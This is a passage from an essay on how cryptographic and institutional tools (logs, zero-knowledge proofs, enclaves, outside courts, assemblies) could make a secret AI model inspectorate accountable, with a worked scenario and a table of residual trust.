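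In Serbia, an intelligence agency ignored a group's legal right to information. A human rights group in Belgrade asked the national intelligence agency how many people it had put under electronic surveillance in 2005. The country's Information Commissioner ordered the agency to answer, but it did not comply. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Serbia and, as Mokrosinska reports, criticised the agency's "obstinate reluctance" to obey. The group needed nearly eight years and an outside court to establish its right to one number. Kitrosser (2007), in *Secrecy and Separated Powers*, argues that rules on openness made through a careful public process have to be realistically enforceable.

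### What the tools change

The case for the tools is that they narrow what people have to take on trust. With only the annual report, a citizen has to believe the Inspectorate about all 200 inspections. With a log, proofs and signed lists of files, she still has to believe that the court is independent, that inspectors and developers aren't colluding and that the cryptography works, but outsiders can investigate each of these separately. For example, a journalist can look into how the court appoints its judges without seeing any warrants.

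The tools can also divide trust among people who would find it hard to conspire. Trask and colleagues (2020) suggest that privacy and environmental groups could share control over calculations on data from household electricity meters, because they have little reason to side with the energy company. The Inspectorate's critics could similarly run witnesses or help generate the proof keys.

The tools also make some lies detectable, even years later. A director who logs a false score today can't quietly correct it when a rival laboratory gets access to the model. Trask and colleagues expect that as the technology matures, companies' claims that they need a copy of someone's data will lose legitimacy. An inspectorate's excuse that any check would expose its secrets should lose legitimacy for the same reason.

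Critics can reply that these checks move authority to people whom voters can't remove. If a proof fails and the software company blames a bug, a member of parliament needs another expert to tell her whether that's true. The chip maker certifies the enclave, the cryptographers choose the proof system and the cleared reviewer explains the rest. Each has a reason to recommend more of their own work.

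The tools also favour what someone can write down as an exact rule. Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, described a similar tendency in *The Audit Society: Rituals of Verification* (1997). Auditors can't repeat all of an organisation's work, so they come to check its systems for controlling the work. The organisation then arranges its activities to leave the kind of evidence that auditors accept. The audit reassures people whether or not anyone has learned much about the work, and when an audit fails, people usually ask for more auditing. Inspectors at the Inspectorate might likewise start to prefer checking 30 listed files to having a long talk with a worried engineer, because only the files would produce a proof that others could verify.

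The most serious objection is that good verification could make too much secrecy seem acceptable. The thresholds in the American framework for testing new models are not public. If officials could prove that a model had met them, the framework would seem more trustworthy, but outsiders still would not know whether the thresholds were any good. Trask and colleagues give the example of a company that analyses its users' behaviour under perfect encryption and still uses the results to manipulate them.

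Supporters have a good reply, which is that people always needed experts to judge secret tests, and before these tools only experts cleared by the government could do so. Anyone can check a public proof, so citizens can choose a hostile expert or a foreign university to do it. That is a real gain on the third question, provided that such people exist and keep looking. There may be very few of them, since the certificate logs are open to everyone, yet the same independent researcher keeps finding important faults.

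Supporters of the tools can also say that they do no harm to the review of matters of judgement, and may help it by saving reviewers from comparing lists of files. Critics would expect that review to suffer, because money and attention tend to go to work that produces a clear result. The Inspectorate could test this by publishing how many hours its reviewer spends reading decisions and talking to people. If that number falls after the proofs are introduced, the critics are right.

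Dividing trust works only if the parties can fail separately. Take three server operators, each with a 10 percent chance of being corrupt. If these chances are independent, all three are corrupt 0.1 percent of the time. Now add a 5 percent chance that the company that wrote their shared software can read everything. The chance that somebody can read the data becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 5.1 percent,

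which is about fifty times as high. Adding a fourth operator would barely reduce it, but having a second company write software for one of the servers would.

Whether verification excuses too much secrecy depends on what the public would get if verification weren't available. A proof about a secret test is better than a bare assurance, which is all the public would otherwise get if the test would teach people to make a weapon. But it is a poor substitute for a harmless retired test that the Inspectorate would otherwise have published. Parliament should therefore approve the secrecy before anyone discusses how to verify what is kept secret, and an official who proposes a proof should first have to explain why she can't publish the document.

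### What each tool leaves to trust

On the question of approval, none of the tools can show that the public accepted the rules of secrecy, so a legislature has to do that. The table below covers the other four questions. After the tool's name, the columns list what the public learns about the secret, which people and assumptions the evidence depends on, and what a member of the public can contest and make happen.

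| Tool | What is shown | Residual trust | What a citizen can do if the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | A document has stayed the same since a certain date | Its contents were true, and its owner will open it | Publish the mismatch, or ask a court that holds a sealed copy to release it |
| Append-only log with witnesses | Nobody has removed or changed an entry | Too few witnesses conspire to create a second version, and staff logged everything | Publish the two conflicting versions, whose signatures prove the fraud |
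| Zero-knowledge proof | Hidden records follow a stated rule | The records are true, the keys are sound and the rule is sensible | Show everyone that the proof fails, though not why |
| Secure multiparty computation | The total of figures that several offices supplied | The offices gave true figures, and the server operators don't all conspire | Compare the total with developers' own counts |
| Secure enclave | A known program processed particular files | The chip maker is honest, reviewers understood the code and the test is good | Ask for a second run elsewhere; she can't run it herself |
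| Totals, bands and noisy counts | How much the Inspectorate does, roughly or exactly | The definitions are fair and the count is complete | Challenge an exact total with other records; a wide band gives her little to challenge |
| Controlled research access | Patterns across many cases | The data are complete, and the panel admits critical researchers | Ask another team to repeat the analysis, or ask the panel why it refused one |
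| Cleared reviewer | An informed opinion about individual decisions | She is competent and independent, and sees what she needs | Read her reasons and press parliament to act; she can't examine the files |
| Repeated audits | How often a second team disagrees with the first | The teams don't share the same blind spots or loyalties | Demand the findings that auditors dropped, or a new team |
| Shared control among rival states | States with opposed interests accepted a finding | They haven't agreed to hide something from their own citizens | Read the recorded votes and vote against her government, if she has free elections |

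Every row of the table leaves someone to trust, but the rows differ in how easily other people can confirm a failure. If someone finds two conflicting versions of the log, anyone with a laptop can confirm the conflict, whatever they think of the person who found it. In a dispute with the reviewer about proportionality, people have to decide whose judgement seems better.

Moving trust to a new party is still an improvement if that party has less reason to lie than the old one and someone can replace it without the Inspectorate's permission. A court that the Inspectorate can't appoint meets both conditions, but a chip maker that supplies all 20 developers and the Inspectorate may not, because it would be hard to replace.

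But hardly anything in the last column forces the Inspectorate to respond. The citizen can publish, compare, ask and vote. In the Symantec case, browser makers could act on what outsiders found in the logs. A law has to provide similar power over the Inspectorate.

### The same technology in two inspectorates

Two versions of the Inspectorate use the same log, proofs, enclaves and statistics. On 3 June, inspectors visit a developer with a warrant for 30 files and open 40. They find signs of a concealed experiment in one of the extra ten, and the Inspectorate suspends the training run. The developer has signed an accurate list of the 40 files, so there can be no valid proof that the inspectors kept to the warrant. On 5 June, a university that checks the log reports that the proof has failed. It can't tell whether the inspectors exceeded the warrant or the software has a fault.

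In the version where the failure can be ignored, the director announces a "technical irregularity" and keeps the suspension in force. Newspapers report it for a few days. Anyone can confirm that the university is right, but no rule requires the director to act. The citizen can answer yes to the question about knowing and perhaps to the one about interpreting the evidence, but she has no control over what happens next.

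For the bound version of the Inspectorate, a treaty makes the suspension order lapse after 72 hours unless the outside court reads the files and confirms it. The Inspectorate also can't issue new suspension orders until it has explained the fault to the court. Within 20 days, the director must appear before an elected assembly that can dismiss her or cut her budget. She can't prevent any of these steps by calling the failure technical.

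The difference affects how inspectors behave before any proof fails. An inspector who considers opening extra files will care about the chance that it costs her something, which is

chance of detection × chance of a penalty after detection.

To use invented but plausible figures, the version that ignores failures might detect 97 percent of breaches and penalise the inspector for 2 percent of those, or about 2 percent of all breaches. If the bound version detects the same share but penalises 90 percent of those, it penalises 87 percent of all breaches. Even if much worse technology caught only half the breaches, the bound version would still penalise 45 percent. A government with a limited budget should therefore pay for the court and the assembly before it pays for better proofs.

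Binding consequences can also do harm. If 1 percent of honest proofs fail because of software faults, and 12 suspension orders each depend on one visit, the chance that at least one order gets into trouble by accident is

1 − 0.99^12 ≈ 11 percent a year.

A developer might refuse to sign the list of files to cause a failure and free a dangerous model. The treaty should therefore separate the penalty for the Inspectorate from the decision about the model. The court could let the faulty order lapse and impose its own pause of up to 14 days while it finds out what happened. If the developer refused to sign without good reason, the court could extend the pause.

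The elected assembly is harder to design because no electorate covers all eight states. Each parliament could send five members, at least two of them from opposition parties, for a total of 40. Sagar's objection to secret committees applies less to this assembly than to most, because a failed proof is public. Members can question the director about it in open session, and any of them can tell voters if her answer was poor. They would still need the cleared reviewer to find out what was in the ten extra files.

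A majority might also protect a director it liked, so the order should lapse automatically, without a vote. The assembly would represent some people badly. Members from a state without free elections would answer to their government, and people outside the eight states would have no members. The treaty could at least let people from any country submit a failed check, and it could require the court to publish a reasoned reply within 30 days.
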